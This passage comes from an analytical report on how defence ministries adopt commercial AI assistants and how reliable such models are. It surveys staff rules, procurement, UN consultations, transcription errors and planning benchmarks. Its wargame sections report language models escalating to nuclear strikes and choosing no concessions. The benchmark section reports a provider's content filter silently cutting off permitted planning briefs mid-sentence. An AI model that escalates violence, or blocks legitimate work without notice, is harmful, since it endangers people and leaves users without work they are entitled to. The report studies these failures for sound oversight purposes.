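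The ministry is a civilian agency whose staff develop defence policy, contribute to advice on deployments and run major equipment projects. It did not hold the number of licences, the cloud risk assessment or the privacy assessment for the tool its staff were using, and it passed those questions to the NZDF. The assessments may exist and be thorough, but a ministry official who wanted to know what the assessors had tested would have had to ask the NZDF.

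The ministry enclosed its staff rules of April 2025, which it had written for a more cautious arrangement:

- Staff could enter only non-sensitive information. As a general rule, this excluded anything the ministry would withhold from a member of the public who asked for it.
- A deputy secretary had to agree before staff put ministry information into an AI tool, and again before they used the output in their work. A request to try a tool had to include a use case and a risk assessment.
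- Staff could not use generative AI on standard NZDF-managed computers, tablets or phones, or sign in to outside services with a Defence email address. The ministry would provide separate devices for trials.
- Staff had to check facts, label information that came from AI, and make its source apparent when a decision rested on it.

Together, these rules amount to a small procurement process in which someone has to state a need, someone has to assess the risk, and a senior person has to answer for the decision. The rules would have caught the invented analyst in the first section.

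By October, though, the approved assistant was available on the standard desktop, and the ministry was still updating its policy to reflect this. The April rules had also been out of date in smaller ways, such as listing Google's Bard among the prominent tools more than a year after Google had renamed it Gemini.

The NZDF was more encouraging, telling staff that the free version of Copilot Chat was available to everyone on its modern desktop and recommending it as a way to explore generative AI without signing up for outside services. It told them not to enter anything above RESTRICTED, which implies that they could enter RESTRICTED information. The ministry's April rules classed RESTRICTED as national security information and barred it. The two organisations shared one licence but therefore had different limits on paper, at least until the ministry finished its update.

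These documents are strong evidence of what New Zealand permitted, since officials wrote them for their own staff and were legally required to release them. They do not describe what staff used the assistant for. They also concern office tools, so they do not show how New Zealand tests AI for operations.

### Ireland: another office controls the desktop

Ireland's Department of Defence gets its core computer systems from the Office of the Government Chief Information Officer, which runs a managed desktop shared among departments. In a reply to parliament published by the Oireachtas (2023), the department said it was keeping the use of AI "for business purposes" under review. It added that the Office's staff had reported already using AI-powered security tools to protect the shared systems.

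At least one kind of AI was therefore running on the defence department's computers because another office had chosen it. Security software is a sensible purchase and is not used to write intelligence summaries, but an AI assistant could be introduced in the same way.

So far the central office has mostly used its position to keep assistants out. According to eolas Magazine, it follows advice from the National Cyber Security Centre and by default does not let staff open AI tools on official devices. In May 2025 the government also advised the whole public service against free generative AI tools, saying they lack suitable management and oversight. RTÉ's *Government publishes new AI guidelines for public service* gives ChatGPT and DeepSeek as examples of these tools.

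This is a cheap and rather good safeguard for a small ministry. A department with no AI specialists can rely on a default that somebody else maintains, and an official who wants an exception presumably has to ask for one. The safeguard applies to the department's official devices, but soldiers in the Defence Forces may work on other systems. The evidence is also brief, and part of it, the reply to parliament, dates from November 2023, when few office suites included an assistant. The default may have changed since.

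### Canada: a list of permitted tasks

Canada's defence department and armed forces (DND/CAF) told staff which tasks they could give to generative AI. DND/CAF's *Artificial Intelligence at your fingertips* (2025) introduced the guidance that May and warned that hostile people could combine seemingly insignificant details into something that threatened national security.

In its guidance, DND/CAF permits four kinds of work, all with unclassified data only. Staff may draft and edit documents, produce briefing visuals such as charts and maps, condense long reports, and get help with translation, which an expert must review. Staff must check everything the tool generates for accuracy and security. DND/CAF names ChatGPT as an example of a public tool that may expose sensitive data and is not secure for its operations.

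According to the staff guidance, public tools take in whatever users enter and use it to answer later queries. Business accounts and privacy settings can prevent this, so the claim is too broad, but it is a safe assumption for a soldier with a free account.

A list of tasks helps staff more than a general call for caution, but these tasks are generic. One of them, condensing long reports, is what the invented analyst did. A Canadian officer could give an assistant news articles and public commentary about a foreign militia and ask for a two-page summary and a map without breaking the data rule. The result would be an intelligence product made entirely from unclassified material. The duty to check for accuracy would still apply, but people outside the officer's unit might not know there was anything to check.

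### Britain: extensive rules and no central record

Besides the AI centre and the directive described in the first section, Britain has an ethics advisory panel from 2021 and five ethical principles from 2022, according to the UK Ministry of Defence's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025). In *Defence Equipment and Support* (2025), an answer to parliament, the minister Luke Pollard said that the agency of that name, which buys and supports the forces' equipment, makes "careful use" of cloud services such as Microsoft's Azure OpenAI Service when it develops software and AI. He said that all such use went through the ministry's security process and followed its AI policy. This is the cloud route with ministry checks, although Pollard did not describe the individual projects or the results of the checks.

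A year earlier the ministry had used AI for work closer to strategy. In October 2024 Pollard disclosed that AI was helping to analyse more than 8,000 responses to the Strategic Defence Review, totalling over 2.2 million words, according to Army Technology's *UK MoD using AI to help prepare defence review outcome*. He said the AI freed the review team for complex tasks, such as challenging submissions in panel sessions, and did not replace human judgement.

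At 250 words a minute, one person would need about 150 hours, or roughly four working weeks, to read 2.2 million words. Analysing the text would take much longer. But a team could have read a good sample and compared its notes with the AI's results, which would have been an easy way to test whether the software missed unusual arguments. Pollard did not say whether the team did this.

The secretariat of the UK defence review refused a freedom of information request to name the AI program used to condense submitted evidence, according to Army Technology's *AI used in UK defence review stays unnamed*. The secretariat argued that disclosure would probably prejudice strategy development and operational capability. It did reveal that the program was segregated from other networks, which is reassuring about leaks, but people who submitted evidence still don't know whether the program was a general-purpose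 model.

Despite these rules, the ministry keeps no central record of AI use in its policy documents, as Thomas reported on 13 November 2026. The most practical objection is that if a model turned out to invent references or drop qualifications, officials would not know which documents to recheck.

In fairness to the ministry, a register of every AI-assisted paragraph would soon be useless, and nobody keeps one for documents written with a spellchecker. New Zealand's labelling rule is more realistic because it concentrates on AI-generated information that a decision relies on. The British reply concerned only policy documents, and the ministry may well keep better records of AI in weapons or intelligence systems.

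### GenAI.mil: approved versions for three million staff

The Pentagon put commercial models on its own platform, GenAI.mil, which opened on 9 December 2025 with a military version of Google's Gemini. On 31 August 2026 it announced that it was adding ChatGPT and Grok. By then the department counted 1.7 million users among its three million military and civilian staff, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access*. Anthropic's Claude was absent because of the company's dispute with the Pentagon.

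Staff may use the new versions for controlled unclassified information, which is sensitive but not secret. The ChatGPT version keeps data inside its own environment, and OpenAI does not train its models on it. A person familiar with its uses at OpenAI told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the vast majority of military work is unclassified, much of it routine paperwork in personnel, logistics and contracting. The Pentagon's examples of uses for Grok were supply-chain management and market research by purchasing officials.

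When the platform launched, a pop-up with the words "I want YOU to use AI" appeared on people's screens, and a senior army official and colleagues wondered whether hackers had put it there. A memo from Pete Hegseth, who heads the department, cleared up the confusion. He expected everyone to log in and start using AI in their work immediately, and wrote that it "should be in your battle rhythm every single day".

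With GenAI.mil, unlike an ordinary subscription, the Pentagon knows who supplies the models, has a contract with each supplier, and controls where the data goes. With a central login, it could also, in principle, establish who used which model and when, which Britain can't do for its policy documents. The published user count may include people who logged in once out of curiosity about the pop-up, and it doesn't separate routine uses, such as writing a holiday roster, from uses such as writing a threat assessment.

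The platform does less to ensure accuracy. Tucker describes the months of testing before ChatGPT's approval as security testing, which can establish whether information leaks but not whether a summary omits a source's doubts. American and British users both have to check for such omissions largely for themselves.

Few states could pay for a platform like this, but a government-wide licence can be far cheaper. Min reports that in August 2025 OpenAI offered the entire American federal workforce a year of ChatGPT Enterprise for $1. Such a low price removes one of the usual reasons for a finance ministry to ask what a product is for. In its statement about the offer, OpenAI mentioned "analysing threats to national security" alongside budgets and day-to-day operations.

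In 2024 the European Commission introduced GPT@EC, its own generative AI tool, on an experimental basis to help staff draft and summarise documents. The Commission is a civilian body, but several small defence ministries could conceivably share a similar service.

### Limits on secrecy and limits on use

The rules in New Zealand, Canada and the United States mainly restrict what information staff may enter.

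| Institution | Tool | Most sensitive information staff may enter |
|---|---|---|
| New Zealand Ministry of Defence, rules of April 2025 | Outside assistants on separate devices | Non-sensitive, with a deputy secretary's approval |
| NZDF, 2025 | Copilot Chat | RESTRICTED |
| DND/CAF, 2025 | Generative AI in general | Unclassified |
| Pentagon, 2026 | ChatGPT and Grok on GenAI.mil | Controlled unclassified |

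Such limits are easy to teach, because documents already carry a classification, and they address a real danger. But a document's classification measures only the harm that would follow if an outsider read it, and a document with nothing secret in it can still do harm if it is wrong. A patrol route drawn from a public road map, for example, could take soldiers over a mined bridge.

The difference matters most for armies with few secret sources. Much of what they know about a neighbour or an armed group probably comes from newspapers, social media and commercial satellite images, all of which a data rule allows. A second rule would have to cover purpose, for example whether the output could influence a deployment, a detention or the use of force. New Zealand's April rules came closest, because a deputy secretary had to see a use case first.

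### Does a ban only move use to private phones?

Many security officials now argue that bans on assistants backfire because staff who find the tools useful will use them anyway, on private phones where the employer can't see it. On this view, it is better to approve a tool and supervise its use. Heaton's article on shadow AI, discussed in the first section, makes this case in its title, *Your policy is why they went around you*. The NZDF's notice reflects the same reasoning when it presents Copilot Chat as a safe alternative to outside services.

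The argument is convincing for short questions but less so for work with files. Kristersson's "What have others done?" takes a few seconds to type and needs no documents, so a block on his official computer would hardly have inconvenienced him. The invented analyst pasted in twelve field reports, which she would have to retype or photograph to use on her own phone. Colleagues in the office could see her doing so, and many secure buildings don't allow phones at all. A block on official devices should therefore reduce bulk processing of documents, which involves most of the sensitive information, much more than it reduces requests for casual advice.

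This reasoning rests on how much effort each task takes, and no measurement in these cases confirms it. The 71% figure in Heaton's article does not confirm it either, because it does not compare workplaces that ban assistants with those that allow them. A ministry could easily misread its network logs, because visits to ChatGPT from official computers would fall to zero after a block even if staff had switched to their phones. An anonymous survey before and after the ban, with a question about private devices, would be much more useful.

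Approved tools also increase total use by more than their supporters tend to recognize. GenAI.mil reached 1.7 million users in less than nine months, with a direct order from the top. Most of them probably had not been using ChatGPT on their phones beforehand. Approval probably reduces leaks per user but greatly increases the number of people who rely on the output. Whether that is an improvement depends on how often the output is wrong and how often people notice.

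Details of a ban can also undermine it. New Zealand's April rules forbade staff to register for outside services with a Defence email address. This keeps official credentials out of those services' databases, but the ministry can't find or close accounts that staff open with private addresses. The separate trial devices were meant to solve this, but staff had to be willing to fetch one.

Bans on named products also leave gaps, because products change names and developers build models into other products. A rule against the DeepSeek app would not obviously stop a contractor from building DeepSeek's downloadable R1 model into a translation tool.

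The weak part of the argument is the word "only". A ban alone will miss short questions, while providing just an approved tool will encourage uses that nobody has examined. Ireland blocks AI tools on official devices by default but allows exceptions, which is a reasonable compromise for a ministry without specialists. It would be better if each exception were tied to a named task.

### What governments told UNIDIR

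Use in New Zealand, Ireland, Canada and Britain is documented partly because outsiders there can question a defence ministry and expect an answer. Ministries elsewhere may use the same products without having to disclose it. These cases therefore can't show how common the practice is, or whether wealthy countries do it more than poor ones.

The United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) gathered views from a much wider group. In 2025 it ran five regional consultations, in Seoul, Geneva, Islamabad, Nairobi and New York, for the governments behind the REAIM summits on military AI. Afina attended all five and summarises them in *The Global Prism of Military AI Governance*, a UNIDIR report published in 2026. Afina attributes most statements to a region or to "a number of participants", so readers usually can't match a practice to a country. The UNIDIR programme that ran the meetings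 lists Microsoft and seven European governments among its supporters, but it seems unlikely that a sponsor shaped the participants' wish to depend less on foreign suppliers.

Participants in the consultations were unsure whether their subject included commercial assistants. When they discussed what the "military domain" covers, they raised the "routine use, by the military, of widely available civilian software", such as cloud services and AI office tools. Several suggested looking to the International Criminal Court, which analyses what something does rather than its formal label. Like SIPRI's definition, that approach would cover an assistant that summarises intelligence.

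Most of the states consulted expected to buy AI from abroad rather than develop their own. Many told UNIDIR that they lacked money, skilled people and digital infrastructure. They worried about depending on foreign technology that did not suit local needs and values, and about their limited capacity to buy it responsibly. They also feared biases from training data that did not reflect their circumstances. An army using a general-purpose model therefore needs to know how well it handles local languages, place names and the names of armed groups.

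Priorities for AI differed by region. In Latin America and the Caribbean, several participants pointed out that their armed forces mostly do non-combat work, such as building airports. Governments there generally welcomed AI for logistics, personnel management and humanitarian support, but some objected to describing greater lethality as an "opportunity". An office assistant largely fits these preferences, so it may be accepted without much discussion. African participants stressed the lack of local data sets, unequal access, low technical literacy and the danger of armed groups acquiring the technology.

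Participants from West Asia and the Middle East said research and development was concentrated in government agencies, and were wary of the growing power of large technology companies. In the Asia-Pacific, Pacific island states remained underrepresented, but South-East Asia's defence ministers had adopted a joint statement on AI cooperation in early 2025.

More states are adopting formal AI strategies. Participants cited national strategies from Ghana, Kenya, Egypt, the Philippines and Viet Nam, among others, although some of these are general documents that may not apply to the military. Participants also reported more concrete measures, including a unit in one country's armed forces that checks whether military AI complies with the laws of war, and the adoption of dedicated large language models for defence ministry systems, with strict protocols and restricted access. Afina doesn't identify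 the country or the models, so they could be open-weight models running on a ministry's own machines or products from a foreign company.

Participants in the meetings noted that in a number of countries the armed forces support the police during national crises, and that both may use the same AI technologies. A licence bought for the police could therefore end up helping soldiers. Participants also noted that buyers and companies typically negotiate contracts for dual-use (civilian and military) technology in peacetime, before any operational use. Few negotiators would then think to ask for terms covering a war they don't expect.

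UNIDIR also ran an exercise in which participants played officials with two months to buy three AI systems during an escalating conflict. For each system, each participant voted for three of ten possible safeguards. For software to support commanders' decisions, participants consistently favoured regular legal reviews, full access to information from before deployment (such as training data and test protocols), and a duty on the supplier to keep the system reliable. Afina cautions that the votes reflect what people said at the meetings, not regional positions. They are still a useful guide to what buyers think they need, but a ministry with an ordinary subscription would struggle to get any of these safeguards.

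Independent audits received few votes for any of the three systems. This is surprising because participants elsewhere in the consultations asked for testing that governments lead or at least approve, and acknowledged that some states had limited resources to assess products themselves. Participants hesitated partly because an outside auditor would learn confidential information about a military's systems. They suggested vetting auditors carefully or giving the job to another government body or parliament. Some may also have preferred safeguards that seemed more immediately useful with two months to go.

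Many participants wanted suppliers to hand over maintenance completely after a sale, but most of these participants said their countries lacked the staff to maintain advanced systems. A ministry choosing between an open-weight model and a cloud service must likewise decide whether to maintain the system itself or rely on the supplier. Participants valued open-source AI for making the technology accessible to poorer countries but also worried that armed groups would use it.

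Many participants from West Asia and the Middle East favoured a network of regional research centres to build skills and exchange good practice. Such centres could presumably also test commercial models for several armies. Participants also wanted help with training and technical capacity, but some pointed out that international aid was shrinking and asked which institution would provide this help.

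## Are general-purpose models reliable enough for security decisions?

A ministry that can't demand its supplier's test protocols has to rely on published experiments, most of which used invented crises or civilian recordings. The results support limited use of current models for searching, drafting and sorting, provided a person can easily check the output against the source, but not relying on a model's advice about whether to strike, escalate or detain someone. Several of the best-known experiments used models from 2023 and 2024 that are now outdated, but later tests have found related problems in newer models.

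### What assurance asks for

Assurance means showing with evidence that a system can do a particular job before people depend on it. *Mind the Gap* (Khlaaf, Myers West and Whittaker, 2024) describes the traditional method in defence and other safety-critical fields as testing the system against "a scoped and falsifiable claim". Officials would normally collect the evidence during the procurement phases that SIPRI describes.

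No test could disprove the claim that "this assistant is good at summaries." For the hypothetical analyst in the first section, a usable claim might be that when the assistant summarises field reports of up to two pages, it leaves out a source's stated doubts in fewer than one summary in a hundred.

| Assurance asks for | An ordinary commercial service offers |
|---|---|
| A defined task and setting | A product for almost any task, wherever the customer uses it |
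| A stated failure rate for that task | Scores on general benchmarks |
| Independent tests | Outside research on the model, seldom on the customer's task |
| A fixed version | Updates on the provider's schedule |
| Known behaviour when the service fails | Filters and outages that the customer can't predict |
| Records of inputs, outputs and versions | Chat histories in individual accounts, unless someone sets up central logs |

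Supporting a stated failure rate takes more testing than people tend to expect. If a colleague checked the analyst's assistant on 200 old reports, as the first section suggested, and found no omissions, the true rate could still be as high as 1.5% at the usual 95% confidence level. A claim of "under 1%" needs about 300 reports without a failure, or about 470 with one. The testing has to start again when the provider replaces the model. Programmers can often choose a dated version and keep it for a while, but people using an ordinary chat app generally get whichever model the provider is currently running.

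The unit also has to know what it will do when the service stops, whether from a technical fault or because the provider withdraws it, as Microsoft did. A written fallback plan won't help much if analysts have stopped practising the manual method.

General benchmarks, such as tests of mathematics or coding, reveal little about how well a model would do military work, and researchers have begun to build military ones. *ARMOR 2025* (Johns, Jin and Zhang, 2026) tested 21 commercial models on 519 questions about the law of war, rules of engagement and American military ethics rules, and reported "critical gaps". The questions follow American doctrine, so a good score would not show that a model understood another army's rules of engagement.

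*WARBENCH* (2026) compared nine models and found that closed commercial models did consistently better than open-weight ones. Reliability also depended on how far the user had compressed the model to fit smaller hardware and on how degraded the incoming information was. A unit or ministry that compresses an open-weight model to run on its own computers therefore can't rely on the full version's score.

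### Speech that nobody spoke

More than a dozen engineers, developers and researchers told the Associated Press that OpenAI's Whisper transcription model was prone to making up text, although OpenAI has promoted it as having near "human level robustness and accuracy" (Associated Press investigation, carried by Fortune, 2024).

In *Careless Whisper*, Koenecke, Choi and colleagues (2024) measured how often Whisper invented text. They cut nearly 40 hours of English-language interviews into 13,140 segments, averaging about ten seconds. The 437 speakers included people with aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke. The researchers ran the segments through Whisper in April 2023 and again in May. Invented text tends to differ each time, so they looked for segments where the two transcripts disagreed and checked these by hand.

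The researchers confirmed 187 segments, or 1.4%, in which Whisper added words that nobody had said. The rate was 1.7% for speakers with aphasia and 1.2% for the others. Over the two runs, these segments produced 312 faulty transcripts, and 38% of those contained something harmful, such as violence, an invented name or relationship, or a false web address. In one recording, a speaker described a boy who was about to take an umbrella. Whisper transcribed that correctly and then added several sentences, including "so he killed a number of people".

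The true rate was probably somewhat higher than 1.4%, since the method would miss invented text that was the same in both runs. But the recordings were interviews in which people retold fairy tales and described pictures, so the figure can't be converted into a rate for intercepted radio calls.

When Koenecke and colleagues ran the 187 segments through Whisper again in December 2023, only 12 still produced invented text, probably because OpenAI had updated the model in late November to skip silences. The update was an improvement, but it also meant that an army that had carefully tested Whisper that spring would have had an out-of-date result by winter. A customer would have had no more say over an update that made Whisper worse.

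Many speech models still produce text when a recording contains no speech. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) cites a 2025 test in which a later version, Whisper large-v3, did so for 40.3% of speech-free recordings. In *Whisper-Aware LLM* (2026), newer models from other developers produced text for at least a quarter of a set of noise files. These figures are far higher than 1.4% because none of the recordings in these tests contained speech, so any text was an error. Such recordings are common in signals intelligence, where a microphone stays open, a channel carries static or a caller says nothing.

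Products that don't carry Whisper's name may have the same fault. According to *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (2026), developers trained other speech models, including Distil-Whisper, on Whisper's transcripts, so those models can inherit Whisper's defects.

The fault seems at least partly fixable. The system that *Whisper-Aware LLM* proposes produced text for only 4.5% of the same noise files, but its developers assembled the test set themselves. A unit without engineers could borrow Koenecke's method, run each important recording twice, and have a linguist check the audio wherever the transcripts differ. This would miss some invented text, but it would cost almost nothing.

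### Illustration 1: three steps at 95% accuracy

Suppose that software transcribes an intercepted call, translates the transcript and summarises the translation, and that each step gets 95% of items right. If the errors at each step are independent, about 86% of calls (0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95) will go through all three steps without an error. On a day with 700 calls, about 100 summaries would be faulty.

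The 95% figure is invented, and real errors are rarely independent. If the same noisy recordings cause errors at every step, the share of faulty summaries could be as low as 5%. If the errors never overlap, it would be 15%. With independent errors, each step would have to be about 98.3% accurate to keep the share at 5%.

The calculation also assumes that no later step repairs an earlier mistake. A good language model can sometimes repair one, for example by working out a misheard place name from the context. But it can also turn a garbled sentence into a fluent wrong one, so the reader loses the clue that they should check the recording. A ministry therefore has to test the whole chain, from audio to summary, rather than multiply the suppliers' figures.

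### What models leave out of a planning brief

*MA-Bench* (Lafuente-Mercado, Sincero and colleagues, October 2026) is probably the most useful recent test of models for army staff work. It tested twenty models on mission analysis, the stage at which a military staff reads everything available and defines the problem before anyone proposes a plan. Most of the researchers work for Scale AI, a company that has helped the Pentagon test language models.

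Planning experts wrote ten fictional crises set in real places, each with ten to twelve documents, such as orders, intelligence summaries and legal annexes. Some reports were unconfirmed, and some figures conflicted. Each model read the documents and wrote a brief of up to 3,000 words. Another model graded the brief against expert requirements, 1,257 in all, such as recognising a particular risk or keeping two missions apart.

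The best model, Muse Spark 1.3, got 62% of the items right. Models met 58% of the requirements that depended on facts stated outright in a single document, 49% of those that required combining several facts, and 33% of those that called for a planning judgement not found in any document. They were good at carrying forward the limits a commander had set, but poor at identifying what the commander still needed to find out.

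About 60% of the failures were plain omissions, and fewer than 2% were clearly incorrect or unsupported statements (a keyword search could not classify 28%). Omissions are hard to catch with the common safeguard of having a person check the output. An officer can find every sentence in a brief correct and still not notice that the most important point is missing. To catch an omission, someone has to read the source documents, which takes up much of the time the assistant saved.

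On average, each brief also contained three to five of the specific errors that experts had listed in advance. One example was treating a moderately confident judgement about who was responsible for something as confirmed fact. The assistant in the invented ministry made a similar error when it stated a rumour about a warehouse as fact.

The provider's content filter cut off nine of Claude Fable 5.1's briefs mid-sentence, including every brief on one of the crises, without a refusal message. Excluding those nine, the model scored about as well as Claude Opus 5, which came third. No accuracy score would predict this failure, and a planner who had tried the model on the other eight crises would have had no warning that it might stop mid-brief on the ninth.

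Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues had no human staff write briefs for comparison, so it is unclear how bad 62% is. Four qualified planners who graded a sample of the results agreed only moderately, at 0.42 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A brief by an experienced officer would surely lose marks too. The researchers also gave each model a single prompt, and a staff that asked follow-up questions might get better results.

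### Advice in simulated crises

Much of the concern about models and escalation goes back to January 2024, when Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues released *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*. They had language models play eight fictional nations for 14 turns, choosing from 27 actions that ranged from diplomatic visits to nuclear strikes. They tested five models in three scenarios and ran each combination ten times.

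The nations tended to build up their forces, and some runs escalated suddenly and unpredictably. GPT-3.5 was the most escalatory of the four models with ordinary safety training. In the scenario that began peacefully, its average escalation score rose from about 10 to 26, where a violent act scored 28 points and a nuclear one 60. Nuclear strikes made up about 0.2% of its actions there, while GPT-4 and Claude 2.0 never launched one. The fifth model, a version of GPT-4 without safety training, chose nuclear action about 7% of the time and once gave the reason "We have it! Let's use it."

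Rivera and colleagues emphasised that their study demonstrated a possible danger. It used models that are now several generations old, and they acted without human supervision, unlike an assistant that an officer consults.

In *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) recruited 214 national security experts to play through a crisis between the United States and China near Taiwan in 48 teams. They then had GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o simulate teams in the same game. GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the experts did, while GPT-4 matched them on 10 and GPT-4o on 9.

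By that count, GPT-3.5, the weakest model, behaved most like the human players, which shows that the measure is flawed. GPT-3.5 was also more inclined than the other models to fire on Chinese vessels, and one such difference may matter more than a dozen matches. The simulated players also agreed with each other far too readily. Lamparth and colleagues described them as pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths, and the choice made no significant difference. A commander who asks an assistant to argue both sides of a plan should know about that result, though current models may well do better.

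*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, February 2026) used newer models in nuclear simulations and got much more alarming results. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash led rival nuclear powers through 21 games and 329 turns. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. At least one model used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. No model ever chose any of the eight available concessions, which ranged from a minor concession to complete surrender.

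GPT-5.2 behaved very differently in games with a deadline. It lost all four of its games without one, mostly through restraint, but won six of the eight with one and crossed the nuclear threshold in all eight. It reached all-out nuclear war twice, both times because a simulated accident escalated its choice to that level. Gemini deliberately chose all-out nuclear war once.

Payne could not fully separate the effect of the deadlines from the effect of the scenarios they appeared in. The games also had winners and losers, so a model that escalated to win was arguably pursuing the goal it had been given. Payne calls the scenarios "deliberately artificial" and does not propose that models make nuclear decisions. But real military requests usually come with a deadline, and a test without one could make a model seem less likely to escalate than it is.

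A larger study that August, *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), found much less nuclear use. In this joint project of CSIS and Scale AI, researchers wrote 151 scenarios, varied the country and wording, and asked eight models to choose among fixed options, collecting about 380,000 answers. In escalation scenarios, every model chose to use nuclear weapons in under 2% of answers, but threatened to do so in 8% to 22%.

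The 2% and 95% rates of nuclear use differ partly because Jensen and colleagues counted single answers, while Payne counted whole games, which averaged about 31 decisions each. If each decision carried an independent 2% chance of nuclear use, nuclear weapons would be used in about 47% of games. The rest of the gap probably comes from how the studies were designed, since Payne's models faced an opponent who was also escalating. Neither number is an estimate of what a model would advise a real government.

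### The same question asked again

A model can give different advice to two officers who ask the same question. In *Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations*, Shrivastava, Hullman and Lamparth (2024) asked five models for written advice in a crisis like the one in Lamparth's game. They ran 20 simulations per model, collected 20 answers in each, and used software to score how much the answers differed in meaning.

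All five models gave answers that differed in substance. Shrivastava and colleagues then turned off the randomness in the models' word choice and reworded the question without changing its meaning. For most models, the rewording could change the advice more than the randomness had. Two officers will seldom phrase a question identically, so a ministry can't solve the problem with a software setting alone.

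The models in that test date from 2023 and 2024, but Jensen and colleagues found the same problem in 2026. They put every question to every model five times, changing only the order of the options. All five answers agreed on just 43% of the escalation questions. For 24%, a model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others.

| | All five answers agree | Mix of nuclear and non-nuclear answers |
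|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 72% | 13% |
| GPT-5.2 | 47% | 21% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 47% | 17% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 25% | 42% |
| All eight models | 43% | 24% |

A consistent model can still have poor judgement. Gemini was the most consistent model and also chose nuclear use most often. Human experts disagree about such questions too, and Jensen and colleagues had no human answers for comparison. But an officer who hears five colleagues disagree knows the question is hard, while one who asks an assistant once gets a single confident answer and would have to ask several more times to find out how much the answers vary.

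A model's advice can also depend on the language it is working in. Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, had nine models advise a nuclear-armed country on the last move of a game against an opponent that could not retaliate. When the country was already winning easily, Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended a launch in 40% of English runs and none of the Japanese ones. When the sides were evenly matched, it did so in 93% of English runs and 17% of Japanese ones. Five other models recommended a launch in most runs in every language.

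Launching was the winning move in the game, and the instructions left out all moral considerations, so the game is not a realistic test of military advice. But it is good evidence that one ministry's results may not hold for another that works in a different language. Small changes to the English prompt also had a large effect. Adding an instruction to reason in English raised Sonnet's launch rate in the easily winning case from 40% to 93%.

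Neither study shows how a model handles a language with little written material. The other languages in Touchent's test, Japanese, French and Portuguese, all have vast amounts of text online, and Jensen and colleagues asked their questions only in English. The Israeli officer who told AP about mistranslations was talking about Arabic, a major world language, so models may well handle smaller languages worse.

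Speech is also difficult because people in much of the world mix languages within a sentence, as *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* points out. Developers have released versions of Whisper tuned for Malay, and an army could commission something similar for its own region. Before doing so, it could run a fairly cheap test in which two native speakers separately transcribe 300 old recordings and a third counts the errors in the software's version that change the meaning. The differences between the two human transcripts would show how much disagreement to expect from people.

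### Illustration 2: a filter for rare threats

Sorting messages is difficult when threats are rare, even though it looks like a safer use than giving advice. Suppose an agency filters a million messages, 100 of which are real threats. If the filter flags 99% of the real threats (its sensitivity) and correctly ignores 99% of the harmless messages (its specificity), it will flag 99 real threats and 9,999 harmless messages.

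| | Flagged | Ignored | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real threats | 99 | 1 | 100 |
| Harmless messages | 9,999 | 989,901 | 999,900 |
| All messages | 10,098 | 989,902 | 1,000,000 |

The filter flags about 10,100 messages, of which 99 are real threats, so the chance that a flagged sender is dangerous is just under 1%. An officer who hears that the filter is "99% accurate" may instead assume that the sender is almost certainly dangerous.

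The filter is still useful, because about one in 102 flagged messages is a threat, compared with one in 10,000 of all messages. At five minutes per message, reading the flagged ones properly would take about 840 hours, or a week's work for 21 people. A large agency could manage that, but a small one would be tempted to skim the messages or act on the flags without checking them.

A second filter of the same quality would reduce the flagged messages to about 198, roughly half of them real threats, but only if its mistakes were independent of the first filter's. Running the same model twice would not work, because it would probably repeat its mistakes. A better second test would use a different source of information, such as a linguist's reading or a check of who was speaking.

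The agency would also struggle to establish that the filter had 99% sensitivity, because that requires testing it on many known threats, and a small country may have only a handful on file.

### How people treat the advice

A person checking a model's output can catch its mistakes only if they are willing to disagree with it. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) concludes that automation bias persists with AI tools. It cites a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with help from an AI system. Participants were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when the correction took extra effort or when they viewed AI favourably. In intelligence work, going back to the original audio takes that kind of extra effort.

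Evidence from soldiers is scarcer and somewhat more encouraging. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin (2026) gave 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, a target to identify. The cadets then received advice from either an algorithm or a human analyst and could change their answer. They were less prone to over-reliance, and trusted the advice more appropriately, than 702 members of the public of similar age and education in nine countries.

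Kahn and colleagues think military education and training with AI may explain the difference, but they say they can't prove it. The cadets volunteered for a survey that took a median of 12 minutes, and no one's life was at risk. West Point also teaches all of them to work with AI. Staff in a ministry that got its assistant through an office software update have probably had no such training, so the result gives little reassurance about how they would use it.

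Accuracy can make over-reliance worse. Kahn and colleagues cite a research review in which people made more over-reliance errors when automation was consistently very accurate than when its accuracy varied. Someone who has read ninety-nine sound summaries has little reason to expect a bad one. A ministry could counter this by occasionally inserting a summary with a known error and recording whether anyone notices, as airport security services do with fake weapons in baggage.

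People can also wrongly reject a machine's output. When the American warship USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 in 1988, its combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner, according to Kahn and colleagues, but the crew, under extreme stress, believed otherwise. Kahn and colleagues also think early reports that Israeli officers had only seconds to judge Lavender's suggestions were probably wrong. They attribute the results to how much confidence Israeli commanders required before a strike. If they are right, people would still have had to decide how much uncertainty to accept, even with a better model.

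### Commercial models or separate military ones?

Khlaaf and colleagues argue that armies may need to keep their systems entirely separate from commercial models. Their argument is more about security and privacy than average accuracy. Two of them work at the AI Now Institute, and a third, Whittaker, works at the messaging service Signal.

Companies train general-purpose models on large amounts of personal information, some scraped from the internet and some bought from data brokers. This information is useful for surveillance and for target lists, and no known method reliably removes it from a finished model. Anyone with access to the model, including an adversary, may be able to exploit it.

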